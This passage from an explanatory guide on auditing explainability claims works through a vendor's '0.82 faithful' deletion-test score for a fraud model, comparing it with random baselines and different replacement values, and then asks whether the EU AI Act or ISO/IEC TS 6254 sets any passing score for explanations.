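The auditor then asks **what a random control scores**. On the same claims, random rankings score 0.74. Most of the 0.82 therefore comes from the model's output falling quickly whichever features the company removes first, not from the explanations. The company's explanations beat the random rankings by 0.08. Since no ranking can score above 1, this lead could be at most 0.26, and the real maximum is probably lower. The explanations therefore achieve at least 31% of the possible lead, which is respectable but much less impressive than a score of 0.82 sounds.

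To find out **how far the settings move the score**, the auditor repeats the test with two other replacement values:

| Replacement | Company's ranking | Random ranking | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Average of the feature | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Value from another real claim | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 |

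The brochure used the replacement with the highest score, so the auditor should ask when and why the company chose it. Zero is an odd value for features such as the claimant's age, so some of the fall in the output may come from how strange the altered claims look. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the lead is largest with averages, which are less extreme. With values from real claims, the test can't distinguish the company's ranking from a random one.

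Sarpong and Commey argue that it's fine for an attribution to depend on its reference input, because researchers use different references to answer different questions. Researchers are at fault when they don't say which reference they used, or when they present the result as the only correct one. The same reasoning applies to the replacement values in a deletion test, which are missing from the brochure.

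**Which conclusion the score supports** is less obvious. The test used only the order of the features, so it isn't evidence that the sizes of the attributions are right. It covered only flagged claims, so we don't know how well the explanations work for claims the model let through. The score is also an average. On about 180 of the 500 claims, the company's ranking did no better than the average random one, so a claims handler can't assume that the explanation on the screen is good.

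Readers may also mistake an attribution for a statement about the world. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have claimed that a feature "caused" a prediction, or that raising a feature by one unit would change the output by the size of its attribution. They point out that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong additional assumptions. A high attribution for the repair cost shows only that the model may treat high repair costs as a sign of fraud, not that they are one.

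Finally, the auditor asks **which people the company tested the explanations with**. The company says that ten of its twelve data scientists found them clear. *Explainability in Focus*, a report on an expert seminar (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), recommends measuring both how well people understand and how well they think they understand, to see whether the two match. The company measured neither, and its data scientists know the model far better than a claims handler would. The fraud-review audit in the previous section also showed that people can feel more confident with an explanation without clearly making better decisions.

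The evidence would support a statement like this:

> For 500 claims that our model flagged, we replaced the input features one at a time, in the order our explanations ranked them, and averaged the model's fraud probability over the replacements. This average was lower than with a random order when we replaced features with zeros (0.18 against 0.26) or averages (0.39 against 0.52), but there was no clear difference when we used values from other real claims (0.45 against 0.47). We have not tested whether the explanations help claims handlers make better decisions.

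If the brochure has room for only one sentence, the company could write, "In two of three tests, our explanations ranked the features that affect the model's output better than chance." This is less impressive than "0.82 faithful", but a customer can check it. If the company couldn't name its metric, the auditor should ignore the 0.82.

### Whether law or standards set a passing score

A customer might also ask whether 0.82 is enough to meet a legal requirement. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act doesn't set a minimum score for explanations or name a metric for their quality. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or lending, and requires providers to design them so that the organisations that use them can interpret the output. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include the system's level of accuracy, "including its metrics",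 and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that is "relevant to explain its output".

The European Commission's *Article 15* page shows a similar difference. The article requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them, but it doesn't mention explanations. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics".

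Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations make using high-risk systems and that significantly affect them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes this as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As with US credit-denial notices, the rule covers what the person has to learn and sets no metric or threshold. A deletion score would be weak evidence of compliance because it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear to anyone.

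The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) as the new date for systems in Annex III of the Act. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that companies will find it hard to show compliance without standard metrics. Their concern is reasonable, but requiring a single score could also do harm. If regulators demanded a deletion score of at least 0.80 without specifying the replacement value, the company in the example would pass if it used zeros and fail if it used averages.

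The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) jointly published the technical specification TS 6254 in September 2025. It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and offers guidance on choosing among them, including for organisations that must comply with regulations. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so whether a system is explainable depends partly on the audience. One clause covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations.

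In a March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC also defined two terms that evaluators could turn into metrics. Behavioural accuracy is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information they receive, much as in the forward-simulation tests described in the previous section. Neither definition sets a passing score. If a company cites the AI Act or TS 6254 in support of a score, the auditor should ask for the exact passage.
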